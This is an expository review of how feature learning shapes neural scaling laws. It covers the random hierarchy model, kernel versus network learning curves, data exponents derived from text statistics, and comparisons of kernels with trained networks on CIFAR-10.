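Each level has its own vocabulary of v features. The researchers draw the rules at random once and keep them fixed for the whole task. No two features can produce the same group, so the low-level features always determine the class. The learner receives the low-level features and the class, but not the levels in between.

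Take eight classes, eight features per level, eight rules per feature, three levels and groups of two. The class becomes two features, then four, then eight. This takes seven replacements with eight options each, so there are 8 × 8⁷ = 8⁸ possible inputs, or about 17 million. A deep convolutional network learns the task from about

n_c · m^L = 8 × 8³ = 4,096

examples, one in every 4,096 possible inputs. Doubling the input length adds one level, which multiplies this cost by eight but squares the number of possible inputs.

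The network can't be exploiting smoothness or a small number of relevant directions, because the label depends on all eight inputs and can change when only one of them does. In this example, every sequence of eight features is also a valid input, so the data do not occupy a small part of the input space.

### Finding synonyms by counting

The network can find the synonyms because low-level groups of features are correlated with the class. The class affects the pair of features in the first two positions, for example, only through the feature one level up. Two synonyms come from the same higher feature, so with unlimited data they occur equally often with any given class. Pairs that are not synonyms usually have different class frequencies, because the rules are random.

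With limited data, random variation in the counts hides these differences. The example has 64 possible pairs and eight classes. According to the theory's estimate, a pair's frequency in a class typically differs from the average by about 35% (√(mv/m^L) = √(64/512)). Among 4,096 examples, each pair occurs with each class about eight times, and the random error in a count of eight is also about 35%. The signal therefore exceeds the noise only with more than 4,096 examples. In general, the two are equal at n_c·m^L examples.

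Once the learner has identified the synonyms, it can replace each pair with a single symbol. This shortens the sequence from eight symbols to four, and the same procedure then works at the next level.

Cagnetta and colleagues show how gradient descent could do this counting. In a small network that receives only the first group as input, one gradient step changes each hidden neuron's response to a group by a weighted sum of that group's class counts. Synonyms have nearly equal counts, so the network begins to respond to them in the same way.

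They then measured whether trained deep networks treat synonyms alike. They replaced an input's groups with random synonyms and recorded how much the activations in a given layer changed. They divided the mean squared change by the mean squared difference between the activations for two unrelated inputs. A result of 1 means that exchanging synonyms changes the activations as much as switching to an unrelated input, and 0 means that it doesn't change them at all. For different vocabulary sizes and numbers of levels, this sensitivity fell from high to low at about n_c·m^L examples, as the test error did.

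In a four-layer network trained on the example above, the second and later layers became insensitive to swaps of the lowest-level synonyms, and the third and later layers also became insensitive to swaps of synonyms one level higher. Both changes happened at about the same training set size, so the network does not need a separate, larger dataset for each level.

Another experiment supports the role of correlations more directly. It kept the hierarchy but used rules for which every group occurs equally often with every class, so a single group gave no information about the label. With two classes, two features and two rules, this task is the parity problem. Deep convolutional networks failed at the task, with errors close to those of guessing for most vocabulary sizes, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Hierarchy alone therefore doesn't make a task easy, even for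 a network with a matching architecture.

### What shallow networks and kernels need

The cost of n_c·m^L applies to deep networks trained in the μP scaling, where features change. Other learners did much worse.

| Learner | Examples needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Deep convolutional network matched to the grammar | n_c·m^L | about 4,000 |
| Deep fully connected network | about s^L times more | about 33,000 |
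| Fully connected network with one hidden layer | a sizeable fraction of all inputs | probably millions |
| NTK of the matched convolutional network | error stays above zero even with nearly all inputs | – |

The deep fully connected network has no built-in locality, so it has to learn which features belong together. It therefore needs about eight times as much training data here, but a network that doesn't learn the hierarchy needs far more. The last two rows are based on experiments with only two levels and four input features, so the figure of millions is an extrapolation.

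The kernel result is striking because the NTK has the same locality and depth as the successful network. The kernel can use the correlations between low-level groups and the class, but it can't use them to build new symbols for the next level. Small training sets wouldn't reveal this difference, because the kernel's learning curve follows the network's when n is well below n_c·m^L.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved part of this picture in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. They showed that a deep convolutional network can learn the model from m^L examples, ignoring smaller factors. Their network trains one layer at a time, starting from the lowest-level features. Each layer applies fixed random features, which approximate a Gaussian kernel, and then learns to predict the class by ridge regression. Its predictions become the inputs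 of the next layer.

In effect, the network is a stack of kernel regressions, each using a representation learned by the one below. Each step therefore needs only a fixed kernel, and the feature learning consists of passing learned outputs upward. The proof assumes that the class frequencies of different groups are distinct enough and that the designer knows the group size s. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more data is still a conjecture based on experiments and heuristic arguments. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves that residual networks trained layer by layer can also learn a class of hierarchical models.

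### From a threshold to a power law

In the random hierarchy model, a deep network's error drops sharply near one training set size, but real learning curves often fall as power laws over several orders of magnitude. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied two changes that produce a power law.

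The first is to make some rules much rarer than others, as some words are much rarer than others. Suppose that at one level the kth most common rule has a probability proportional to k^(−(1+z)). A rule with probability f takes about v·m^(L−1)/f examples to learn, so the network learns common rules first. The remaining error comes from rules that are still too rare, and it falls with exponent

β = z/(1 + z)

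For z = 1, β is 0.5, so ten times the data reduces the error to 32% of its earlier value. The power law begins only after about v·m^(L−1) examples. The hierarchy determines how much data the network needs before it starts improving, while the slope after that depends on the rule frequencies. Measured curves for convolutional networks agreed well with these predictions. A learner that memorizes single features with this distribution has the same exponent, so we can't tell from β alone whether a network has learned the hierarchy.

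The second change is to predict the last symbol of the sequence from the earlier ones instead of predicting the class. Symbols close to the end are strongly correlated with the last one, and distant symbols only weakly. The network therefore learns in steps, each of which lets it use a longer stretch of context. Every further level requires about m² times as much data, and reduces the remaining loss by a constant factor. Together the steps approximate a power law with

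β = ln(v^(s−1)/m) / (2 ln m)

With 16 features per level, eight rules per feature and groups of two, β is about 0.17. Making some rules rarer changes the shape of the steps but not this overall slope. The hierarchy alone can therefore produce a power law in learning to predict the next symbol.

### Data exponents from the statistics of text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta and colleagues apply the idea of a growing context to real text without assuming any grammar. They measure two properties of a text collection.

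- **Correlation between distant tokens.** For each distance t, they tabulate how much more or less often than chance each token occurs t places after each other token. The table's largest singular value measures the strongest such pattern, and falls roughly as t^(−c).
- **Uncertainty about the next token.** This is the entropy of the next token given the previous t tokens. It falls toward a limit as t grows, and the part above the limit shrinks roughly as t^(−h).

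The exponent then follows in two steps. With n training tokens, random errors in the correlation table are of order n^(−1/2), so the model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about n^(1/(2c)). If it quickly learns to make good use of all the context within that distance, its remaining excess loss is the extra uncertainty from not using anything further back. Substituting the distance into t^(−h) gives

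β = h/(2c)

| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Wikipedia articles |
| Entropy exponent h | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent c | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted β | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Growth in usable context for 10× data | 3.7× | 3.4× |
| Excess loss left after 10× data | 65% | 72% |

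Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The slope depends somewhat on which part of the curve they fit, so they don't report a single measured β to compare with each prediction. The 95% intervals for the fitted slopes overlapped the predicted range for fits to as many as ten of the first 12 points on TinyStories, and to all eight points on WikiText.

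A second test examines the mechanism. The theory implies that dividing n by t^(2c) and multiplying the loss by t^h should make the loss curves for different context lengths t coincide, and they nearly did. The networks also improved their use of short contexts, up to 12 tokens, faster than their overall loss fell, as the second step of the derivation requires.

The agreement is good, but the prediction requires more than the raw text. There are too many possible contexts to estimate the entropy by counting, so the researchers estimated h from the losses of a network trained on the largest dataset. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that h does describe the text. Still, anyone using the formula has to train at least one good model first.

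The two predicted exponents also differ by only 0.044, with a combined uncertainty of about 0.028, so they provide little evidence that β varies between text collections. The usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, while the largest language models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. It is unclear whether the same mechanism controls the exponents of those models.

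The researchers did not run a kernel on either text collection or calculate a fixed-kernel prediction for either one. They expect kernels to have much smaller exponents, mainly because kernels fail on simple grammars. This inference is reasonable, but the gap in β on real text remains unmeasured. The closest fixed-feature result is in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026), which uses fixed random representations of tokens to predict how error falls with a model's width. The predicted curves closely match experiments on WikiText2 and OpenWebText, so fixed features can reproduce some scaling laws of text, but the match is not evidence about how error depends on the amount of data.

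### How closely do grammars resemble natural data?

Researchers have long used grammars to model sentence structure, and have also used them to describe meaning and images. The random hierarchy model is much simpler than any of these grammars. Every input has the same tree, every group has the same size, and no group has two meanings.

Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) removed some of these restrictions in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*. Each of their rules produces two or three symbols, so sentences vary in length and the learner must work out where each part begins and ends. The same string can also have several readings, as in "the complex houses", where "houses" may be a noun or a verb. They predicted that the number of examples needed still grows only as a power of the vocabulary size and the number of rules, and experiments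 with convolutional networks and transformers confirmed this. The original model's learnability therefore doesn't depend on its fixed tree, though all the trees in the new model still have the same depth.

The random choice of rules matters more, since it creates the correlations that networks need. Measurements on TinyStories and WikiText show strong correlations between nearby tokens, so natural language is probably closer to the random grammar than to the version without correlations. Even so, networks may not represent text hierarchically, as a grammar does. Cagnetta and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a hierarchical and a non-hierarchical explanation fitted the training data equally well, and neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical one.

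The evidence is weaker for images. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, might correspond to three levels and between five and 15 synonyms per feature. The formula then gives a training-set size of about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, roughly the range in which a ResNet-18 learns the dataset. But they chose plausible values for the number of levels and synonyms rather than measuring them, and the resulting range is so wide that the agreement is a weak test of the formula.

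Kernels also do much better on photographs than on the random hierarchy model. The Myrtle kernel classifies most CIFAR-10 test images correctly after training on a tiny fraction of all possible images. Photographs must therefore contain a lot of structure that a fixed kernel can use and that the grammar lacks, such as local patterns and smooth variation. The grammar shows that hierarchy can make a kernel fail completely, but it probably exaggerates how much a kernel loses on real images.

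## For which tasks does feature learning change the exponent?

Feature learning changes the data exponent β when it concentrates the target in fewer features than the initial kernel did. Strengthening all the existing features together only speeds up training. In one solvable model, this speed-up nearly doubles the exponent in training time for very hard tasks but leaves β unchanged. In other models, where the network has to find a few important directions among many that look alike, a fixed kernel's learning curve stays nearly flat over a wide range of n, while the network's falls as a power law.

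### Hard, easy and super-easy tasks

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, built a model that needs only the initial kernel's eigenvalues and the target coefficients. Its inputs are the eigenfunctions of an infinite-width NTK, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. A two-layer linear network learns from them:

f(x) = (1/N) w · Aψ(x)

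Here ψ(x) is the list of scaled eigenfunctions, the matrix A mixes them into N features, and the vector w combines these features into an output. Gradient descent trains both w and A, and a richness parameter ρ sets how fast A learns. At ρ = 0, A keeps its random initial values and the model is lazy. When ρ is positive, the features change, and the kernel changes with them. The new features must be combinations of the N initial ones, because otherwise a model with a single feature could fit any target.

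Suppose again that λ_i ∝ i^(−a) and v_i² ∝ i^(−b). The difficulty of the task depends on the *source exponent*

s = (b − 1)/a

In lazy training with unlimited data and width, the error falls with training time t as t^(−s). The squared RKHS norm of the target is Σ v_i²/λ_i, which is proportional to Σ i^(a−b). This sum is finite only if b > a + 1, which is equivalent to s > 1. Hard tasks are those with s < 1, whose targets lie outside the RKHS.

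| Class | Condition | For a = 2 | Time exponent, lazy | Time exponent, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | b < a + 1 | b < 3 | s | 2s/(1 + s) |
| Easy | a + 1 < b < 2a | 3 < b < 4 | s | s |
| Super-easy | b > 2a | b > 4 | s at first | s at first |

On super-easy tasks, with or without feature learning, the error falls so fast that noise from random batches eventually becomes the main source of error and slows the decline. Feature learning can lower the error by a constant factor on easy and super-easy tasks, but it doesn't change the exponent.

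### Why a growing kernel helps with hard tasks

The feature-learning exponent follows from a feedback between the kernel and the error.

1. To fit the target, w has to grow. A larger w makes the output more sensitive to changes in A, so the kernel grows too. It grows at a rate proportional to ρ times the part of the target that the network has not yet learned.
2. Suppose this part falls as t^(−χ). If χ is above 1, the total growth is finite, and the kernel ends up larger by a constant factor. If χ is below 1, the kernel keeps growing as t^(1−χ).
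3. The network learns mode i at a speed proportional to λ_i times the size of the kernel. By time t it has learned the modes with eigenvalues above about t^(−(2−χ)). A kernel of constant size would have got only as far as t^(−1).
4. The error left in the weaker modes then falls as t^(−s(2−χ)). This must agree with the assumed t^(−χ), so χ = s(2 − χ), which gives χ = 2s/(1 + s).

The kernel's total growth is proportional to the squared RKHS norm of the target. This norm is infinite for a target outside the RKHS, so the kernel never stops growing, which explains why feature learning changes the exponent only for such targets.

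Step 3 implies that the time to learn a mode is proportional to λ_i^(−(1+s)/2). For very hard tasks, this scaling approaches λ_i^(−1/2), which Karkada and colleagues measured when they trained μP networks on single polynomials.

The richness ρ affects when the speed-up starts but not the final exponent. The model follows the lazy curve until about t = ρ^(−1/(1−χ)). With χ = 0.26 and ρ = 0.01, that is about 500 times as long as the strongest mode takes to learn in the lazy regime. A weakly rich network can therefore look lazy in a short experiment.

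### What the speed-up does for the learning curve

For the earlier example, where a = 2, b = 1.3 and s = 0.15, the table shows how the error depends on each resource when the others don't limit it. Compute is the number of features times the number of training steps, with the split between them chosen to minimize the error.

| Resource | Lazy exponent | Needed to halve the error | Feature-learning exponent | Needed to halve the error |
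|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 0.15 | 100× | 0.26 | 14× |
| Compute | 0.10 | 1,000× | 0.14 | 140× |
| Number of features | 0.30 | 10× | 0.30 | 10× |
| Training examples | 0.30 | 10× | 0.30 | 10× |

When s is close to zero, feature learning nearly doubles the exponent for training time. The compute exponent rises less, by at most 50% for a = 2, because the exponent for the number of features stays the same. Feature learning also changes how best to divide extra compute between features and training time. With ten times the compute, the lazy model should have 2.2 times as many features and train 4.6 times as long, while the feature-learning model should have 2.9 times as many features and train 3.4 times as long.

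The last row describes the learning curve. When the model trains to completion on n examples, Bordelon and colleagues find that the exponent is β = min(b − 1, 2a) with or without feature learning, the same as for a fixed kernel with zero ridge. Their calculation gives the same budget equation as for a fixed kernel.

A larger kernel doesn't help here. In kernel regression with zero ridge, multiplying the whole kernel by a constant doesn't change the predictions, because the factor cancels between k(x) and K⁻¹. The kernel also gains a component along the target, but this doesn't change the exponent in this model, presumably because the network has to estimate that component from the same n examples.

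The two exponents are easy to confuse when every training step uses fresh examples, because the number of examples then grows in proportion to training time. The error therefore also falls with the number of examples seen, with exponent 0.15 in the lazy regime and 0.26 with feature learning. Both are worse than the 0.30 that kernel regression achieves by fitting the same examples completely.

### Tests on nonlinear networks

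Bordelon and colleagues first tested the time exponents on inputs from a circle. They trained four-layer networks of width 512, with powers of ReLU as activations, on targets whose waves of frequency k have amplitude k^(−q). Raising ReLU to the power m gives a = 2m and s = (2q − 1)/(2m), so the activation helps to determine whether a target is hard. For q = 1.7, the task is easy for an ordinary ReLU network, with s = 1.2, but hard for a squared ReLU network, with s = 0.6 and a predicted time exponent of 0.75. The measured slopes agreed well with the predictions across the targets and activations the researchers tested.

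They then trained convolutional networks on two large sets of synthetic images. For MNIST-1M, which contains generated digits, the initial kernel gave s = 0.3 and thus a predicted exponent of 0.46, which described the feature-learning network well. For CIFAR-5m, the kernel of a residual network gave a ≈ 2 and s ≈ 0.075, for a predicted exponent of 0.14. The error fell at this rate at first and faster later, especially in networks with stronger feature learning. A small test with a transformer on web text also gave roughly twice the lazy exponent, although it used cross-entropy loss and the theory assumes squared error.

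All of these experiments used a continuous supply of data, so they support the time exponents but don't test the claim about β. For CIFAR-5m, the measured spectrum implies β = 0.15, close to the 0.13 that Adlam and colleagues found with a different convolutional kernel. But Vyas and colleagues measured clearly larger data exponents for networks than for their kernels, and Paccolat and colleagues derived such an increase for the stripe model. The linear model therefore omits something that affects β. The late acceleration on CIFAR-5m is also evidence of an omission, and Bordelon and colleagues suggest that real networks may learn features that are not combinations of the initial ones.

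### How sudden transitions add up to a power law

A different family of models starts from a target made of many features, each along its own direction in the input space:

y = Σᵢ cᵢ g(θᵢ · x)

The directions θᵢ are orthogonal, the inputs vary equally in all directions, and the strengths, ordered from largest to smallest, follow cᵢ² ∝ i^(−b). The exponent b describes the target's own features and doesn't depend on any kernel.

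A network typically learns each such feature suddenly. With noisy labels, the random error in an estimated direction is of order d/n, because the direction has d coordinates. The network cannot detect feature i until cᵢ² exceeds this error, so learning it takes a number of examples proportional to d·i^b. The table gives the results for b = 2, assuming that the first threshold is at n = d and that a learned feature leaves no error.

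| Features learned | n/d | Error left | Reduction due to the latest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 1 | 39% | 61% |
| 2 | 4 | 24% | 39% |
| 3 | 9 | 17% | 28% |
| 10 | 100 | 5.8% | 10% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 1% |

The first few transitions are clearly visible as steps in the learning curve. By the hundredth, each step lowers the error by only 1% and the next follows after 2% more data, so the curve looks like a straight line on logarithmic axes. Going from 10 to 100 features takes 100 times the data and divides the error by 9.6, which gives an exponent of 0.49.

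More generally, suppose that feature i needs a number of examples proportional to i^τ. After n examples the network has learned about n^(1/τ) features, and the rest leave an error proportional to n^(−(b−1)/τ). With τ = b, as in the table,

β = (b − 1)/b

which is 0.5 for b = 2. The strengths have to fall slowly for the steps to blend. If each feature had half the squared strength of the one before, every transition would halve the error and take twice as much data as the last. The curve would remain a staircase however far it extended.

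Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* that gradient descent can produce such a sum. They trained both layers of a network together, using each noiseless example once, on features with an information exponent above 2, which have long plateaus before they are learned. Once a neuron has learned a feature, that feature no longer contributes to the error, and the remaining neurons can learn others.

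At a fixed learning rate, the time needed to learn feature i is proportional to 1/cᵢ, so the error in a single run falls with exponent 2(b − 1)/b. But learning a weaker feature reliably also requires smaller steps. When the learning rate is chosen separately for each n, the number of examples needed to learn feature i grows as 1/cᵢ², and the exponent is (b − 1)/b. For b = 2, the error falls as 1/n within a run and as 1/√n across runs of different lengths, each with its best learning rate. The exponent of a training curve can thus be twice that of the learning curve.

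*Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument about training time to attention layers, convolutions and mixtures of experts. Near zero weights, all of these reduce to the same quadratic model, in which modes switch on one after another and many small switches together produce a power law. The paper leaves the dependence on the number of examples as a separate question.

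### Networks that select features

In *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied two simple networks with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. They considered the case where the amount of data limits performance and training always finds the best weights.

In the *diagonal network*, each input coordinate passes through two weights, uᵢ and wᵢ, so the network is a linear function with coefficients uᵢwᵢ. For a given coefficient, the weight-decay penalty (uᵢ² + wᵢ²)/2 is smallest when the two weights are equal in size, and it then equals the coefficient's absolute value. Weight decay therefore acts on the coefficients as the penalty of the LASSO, a standard statistical method that sets small coefficients exactly to zero.

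The *quadratic network* sums the squares of many linear functions of the input. It is equivalent to a symmetric matrix. Weight decay penalizes the sum of that matrix's eigenvalues, so the network keeps a few strong directions and sets the weak ones to zero. Learning a direction takes about d times as many examples as learning a single coefficient, but the two networks otherwise have nearly the same exponents.

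A fixed kernel can't select in this way. In the diagonal network's task, the corresponding kernel gives all d coordinates the same eigenvalue. With 10,000 coordinates and 1,000 examples, the kernel can learn at most a tenth of the target on average under the budget rule, which leaves at least 81% of the squared error. In the quadratic task, it must divide its budget among about d²/2 functions. Feature learning therefore produces a power law at sample sizes far too small for the kernel, whose learning curve is still nearly flat there.

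With label noise and weak weight decay, the quadratic network goes through several phases as n grows. The eigenvalues in the last column are those of the learned matrix.

| Number of examples | Test error | Eigenvalues of the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Below d | Flat | Mostly zero, with a few due to noise |
| Above d | Falls with exponent (b − 1)/b | A bulk of noise, with one outlier for each learned feature |
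| Approaching d² | Rises to a peak | The noise grows and dominates |
| From d² to d^(1+b) | Falls as 1/n | The bulk shrinks and more outliers emerge |
| Above d^(1+b) | Falls as 1/n | A heavy tail that copies the target's power law |

The second phase can be short. For b = 2 and d = 800, the scaling formula predicts that it ends at roughly 20·d examples. After that, fitted noise dominates the error, which rises even though the network keeps learning new features.

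A suitable weight decay prevents this by setting the noise to zero. The exponent then stays at (b − 1)/b until n reaches d^(1+b), where the network has learned essentially all the features. No method can achieve a better exponent on this task. Without label noise, the exponent is b − 1 until about d² examples, after which the network can recover the target exactly.

If weight decay is fixed at a high value, the curve has a steeper section with exponent 2(b − 1)/b, because the penalty has less influence as data accumulate. The error starts higher and is never lower than with the best weight decay, so a larger exponent does not always mean better learning.

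The spectra in this model could explain why large networks with heavy-tailed weight spectra tend to generalize well. The model's error has three parts: features the network missed, noise it fitted, and inaccuracy in the features it learned. In the spectra, outliers represent learned features and the bulk represents noise. A heavy tail appears once the network has learned enough features for their strengths to follow the target's power law. The tail therefore results from successful learning, but only when the target's feature strengths follow a power law.

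The derivation uses equations outside the range where they have been proved, though simulations with d from 100 to 800 agreed closely. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues then proved the noisy exponent for a broader class of targets in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026). The features in these targets are even functions of each direction with a nonzero quadratic component, and their number stays fixed while d goes to infinity.

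The proof also shows how a network can reach this exponent. A matrix built from the inputs and transformed labels develops one outlier eigenvalue for each detectable feature, and the first steps of gradient descent approximately multiply the weights by this matrix. A network that takes its directions from half the data and fits its output weights on the other half recovers the directions at the best possible rate. In a simulation with ten features, b = 2 and d = 2,000, the slope changed near n/d = 100, where the tenth feature should appear.

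The shape of each feature can lower the exponent, so two targets with identical strengths can have different exponents for a practical learner. If the quadratic component is zero, as it is for the fourth Hermite polynomial, efficient algorithms of the type studied need about d·i^(2b) examples to detect feature i. This halves the exponent, to 0.25 for b = 2. More powerful but slower methods could probably still achieve 0.5.

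### Wide networks and the number of learnable features

In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) let the number of features k grow in proportion to the input dimension d. They study an ideal Bayesian learner that knows everything about the network that produced the labels except its hidden weights. Its error is the lowest that any training method can achieve on average with the same data.

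With Δ for the variance of the label noise and ε for the learner's remaining error, feature i becomes learnable when

(n/d) · cᵢ² / (Δ + ε)

exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation function. The remaining error appears beside the label noise because features that the learner doesn't know look like noise to it. Below the threshold, the learned direction has no overlap with the true one, and above it the overlap jumps to a positive value. The jump occurs for activations with no quadratic component. For others the transition may be gradual, although the researchers expect the same exponents.

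Each learned feature leaves an error of order d/n. If k_c features are learnable and b is above 1, the total error is of order

ε ≈ k_c · d/n

At first, the number of learnable features k_c grows as (n/d)^(1/b), which gives β = (b − 1)/b. Once n is of order d·k^b, all k features are learnable. More data then only improve the estimates, and β = 1.

To test whether ordinary training comes close to this limit, Nguyen and Barbier trained networks with Adam on a target with 100 features in 200 dimensions and b = 2. Networks with about k_c hidden neurons followed both predicted slopes, 0.5 and then 1. Networks with all 100 neurons did worse on small training sets because the extra neurons fitted noise, and their curve was steeper there because it started from a higher error. At the largest training sizes, about 5% of the features remained unlearned and the slope fell below 1. This could be a limit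 of efficient algorithms or a result of the training settings.

The theory relies on unproved assumptions about how the features interact. Simulations of the Bayesian learner matched the predicted errors, but they started with the learnable features already in place, so they didn't test how many features a learner would find by itself.

The fractional exponent also depends on depth. For a target network with two wide hidden layers, nothing is learnable until n is of order k₁d, where k₁ is the width of the first layer. After that, the ideal learner's error falls as 1/n however the output weights are distributed, so a power law in those weights doesn't guarantee a fractional exponent in a deeper network.

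### Why the models disagree

| Model | What learning can change | How training works | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordelon and colleagues | The strength of the initial features and their combinations | Gradient descent to completion, no label noise | min(b − 1, 2a), the same as for the kernel |
| Defilippis and colleagues (2025) | Which coordinates or directions the network uses | Best weights with tuned weight decay | b − 1 without noise, (b − 1)/b with noise |
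| Ren and colleagues | The directions of the neurons | One pass, no label noise | (b − 1)/b |
| Nguyen and Barbier | The directions of the neurons | Ideal Bayesian learner, noisy labels | (b − 1)/b, then 1 |

The formula b − 1 appears in the first two rows, but b means something different in each. In the first row, it describes how fast the target's coefficients fall when ordered by the initial kernel's eigenvalues. In the other rows, it describes how fast the target's own features weaken when sorted by strength. A target can have a few strong features that the initial kernel spreads over thousands of equally weak modes. A network benefits from the faster decay if it finds those features, but not if it only strengthens the initial modes.

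The last three models assume this situation. Their inputs have equal variance in every direction, so the kernel has no information about which directions matter. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that real images provide a good deal of this information. A realistic model would need both an informative initial kernel and features outside that kernel's order.

A difference between the exponents for data and model size is not evidence that a network learns features, because it can also arise when the features are fixed. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) describes a case in which some of the fixed features are active in very few examples. If feature j is active with probability 1/j², then 10,000 examples contain roughly the first hundred features and some rarer ones. A larger model can represent more features, but it can't learn the weight of one that never appears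 in the data. The error therefore falls more slowly with the number of examples than with model size.

### How to classify a real dataset

To classify a task as hard or easy, one measures a and b by diagonalizing the initial kernel on a large labelled sample. The task is hard if b − 1 is less than a. For the residual network on CIFAR-5m, b − 1 was about 0.15 and a was about 2, so the task is hard by a wide margin.

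A rough value of b is often enough to tell whether a task is hard. The eigenvalues of these kernels have a finite sum, so a is above 1, and any task with b below 2 must be hard. Spigler and colleagues measured values of b well below 2 for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so image classification is typically hard in this sense, even when networks do it almost perfectly.

Another check is to calculate yᵀK⁻¹y, the squared norm of the function that fits n labels exactly, as n increases. This norm levels off if the target is in the RKHS and keeps growing if it isn't. Label noise also makes it grow, so this check needs clean labels.

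These measurements predict whether feature learning will improve the exponent in training time, but not whether it will improve β, because they describe the target only in terms of the initial kernel. Predicting an improvement in β would require knowing how the target's strength is distributed among the features a network can learn, and nobody has a standard way to measure this before training.

Nguyen and Barbier's relation suggests an indirect test. If the best width grows as n^u, the error should fall with exponent 1 − u. For b = 2, ten times the data should make the best network about three times as wide and cut its error to about a third. The test requires a task where networks wider than the best width do measurably worse, but extra width often doesn't hurt well-regularized networks measurably.

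## When does ignoring feature learning do no harm?

Ignoring feature learning does little harm when the initial kernel already suits the task. On some tasks the kernel even generalizes better than the network, most clearly for fully connected networks trained on images, but it then mispredicts the network's error. Convolutional networks with pooling usually generalize better than their kernels.

### Kernels against networks on CIFAR-10

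In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) compared three architectures with their infinite-width kernels. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 units, and the convolutional ones had eight layers of 512 channels. One convolutional design used pooling, which here averages each channel over the whole image before the output layer. They first trained each network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error, a small learning rate and no weight decay, which should keep it close to its kernel. Then they added common training practices to see which ones changed the result.

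The table shows accuracy on test images. Network results use the better of two weight scalings, and kernel results use the best ridge.

| Architecture | Network, basic training | Network with large learning rate, weight decay and early stopping | NTK | NNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8% | 55.4% | 58.3% | 58.6% |
| Convolutional, without pooling | 60.7% | 77.5% | 66.8% | 66.7% |
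| Convolutional, with pooling | 80.6% | 83.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% |

The fully connected kernels beat their network under both kinds of training. Averaging the outputs of 64 networks with different random starts removed the difference. A single network's output depends on its random start, which adds to its error, whereas kernel regression predicts the average over starts. The kernel therefore modeled the average of many fully connected networks well, but a single one poorly. The loss function also mattered, since the best fully connected network trained on cross-entropy reached 59.0%, about the same as the kernels.

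For the convolutional network without pooling, changing the training settings reversed the result. Most of the gain came from combining weight decay with early stopping, which reached 75.9% even at a small learning rate. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, while the ridge in NTK regression corresponds to pulling them toward their initial values, so weight decay can make even a very wide network behave differently from its kernel. A learning rate above a critical value can also do this, because the network then no longer follows its linear approximation.

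This architecture may gain so much because, without pooling, weight sharing has no effect on its infinite-width kernel. In the network, weight sharing makes a convolutional layer's response shift along with the image. Lee and colleagues shifted the test images to see whether finite networks use this property. A wide convolutional network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, but a narrower convolutional network with weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly. They conjecture that networks can exploit weight sharing without pooling only when they are far from the kernel regime.

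With pooling, a different fixed kernel recovered most of the network's advantage. Rescaling the images to make their variance more equal across directions raised the NNGP's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.5%. According to the eigenvalue formula of Karkada and colleagues, such rescaling strengthens the modes along directions in which the images vary little. Some of the apparent benefit of feature learning may therefore come from a poor choice of kernel or preprocessing.

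The NNGP also did at least as well as the NTK in most of the comparisons, which included CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST. The NNGP corresponds to training only the output weights, so the NTK's linearized training of the hidden layers brought little benefit on these tasks.

These results come from one training set size, so they can't be used to estimate exponents. The fully connected kernel might lose its lead with more data. When Lee and colleagues added flipped and cropped copies of the images, the best fully connected network trained on squared error reached 69.4% accuracy and the best kernel 62.4%. This comparison is slightly unfair to the kernel, because they averaged kernel predictors fitted separately to different altered copies. But Adlam and colleagues fitted one kernel to the whole expanded dataset, and it still had a higher error than the network.

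### The better regime depends on architecture and data

A network differs from its infinite-width kernel in both width and the amount of feature learning. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2019) varied the two separately by multiplying the change in the network's output since initialization by a constant α. A large α makes training lazy, and a small one lets the kernel change. For a network of width h, the boundary between the regimes lies at α of order 1/√h.

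They varied α over 11 orders of magnitude, using 10,000 training images sorted into two classes.

| Architecture | Dataset | Regime with lower error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, EMNIST letters, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Lazy |
| Fully connected | MNIST reduced to its ten leading principal components | Feature learning, by a small margin |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Feature learning |
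| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | Unclear, with the best result at an intermediate α |

On Fashion-MNIST, lazy networks still did better after Geiger and colleagues averaged 20 of them, so smaller variation between random starts doesn't fully explain their advantage. This variation shrank as 1/√h in both regimes. Geiger and colleagues also found that regression with the after-kernel gave essentially the same error as the trained network. So where feature learning did harm, training on the labels had made the initial kernel worse.

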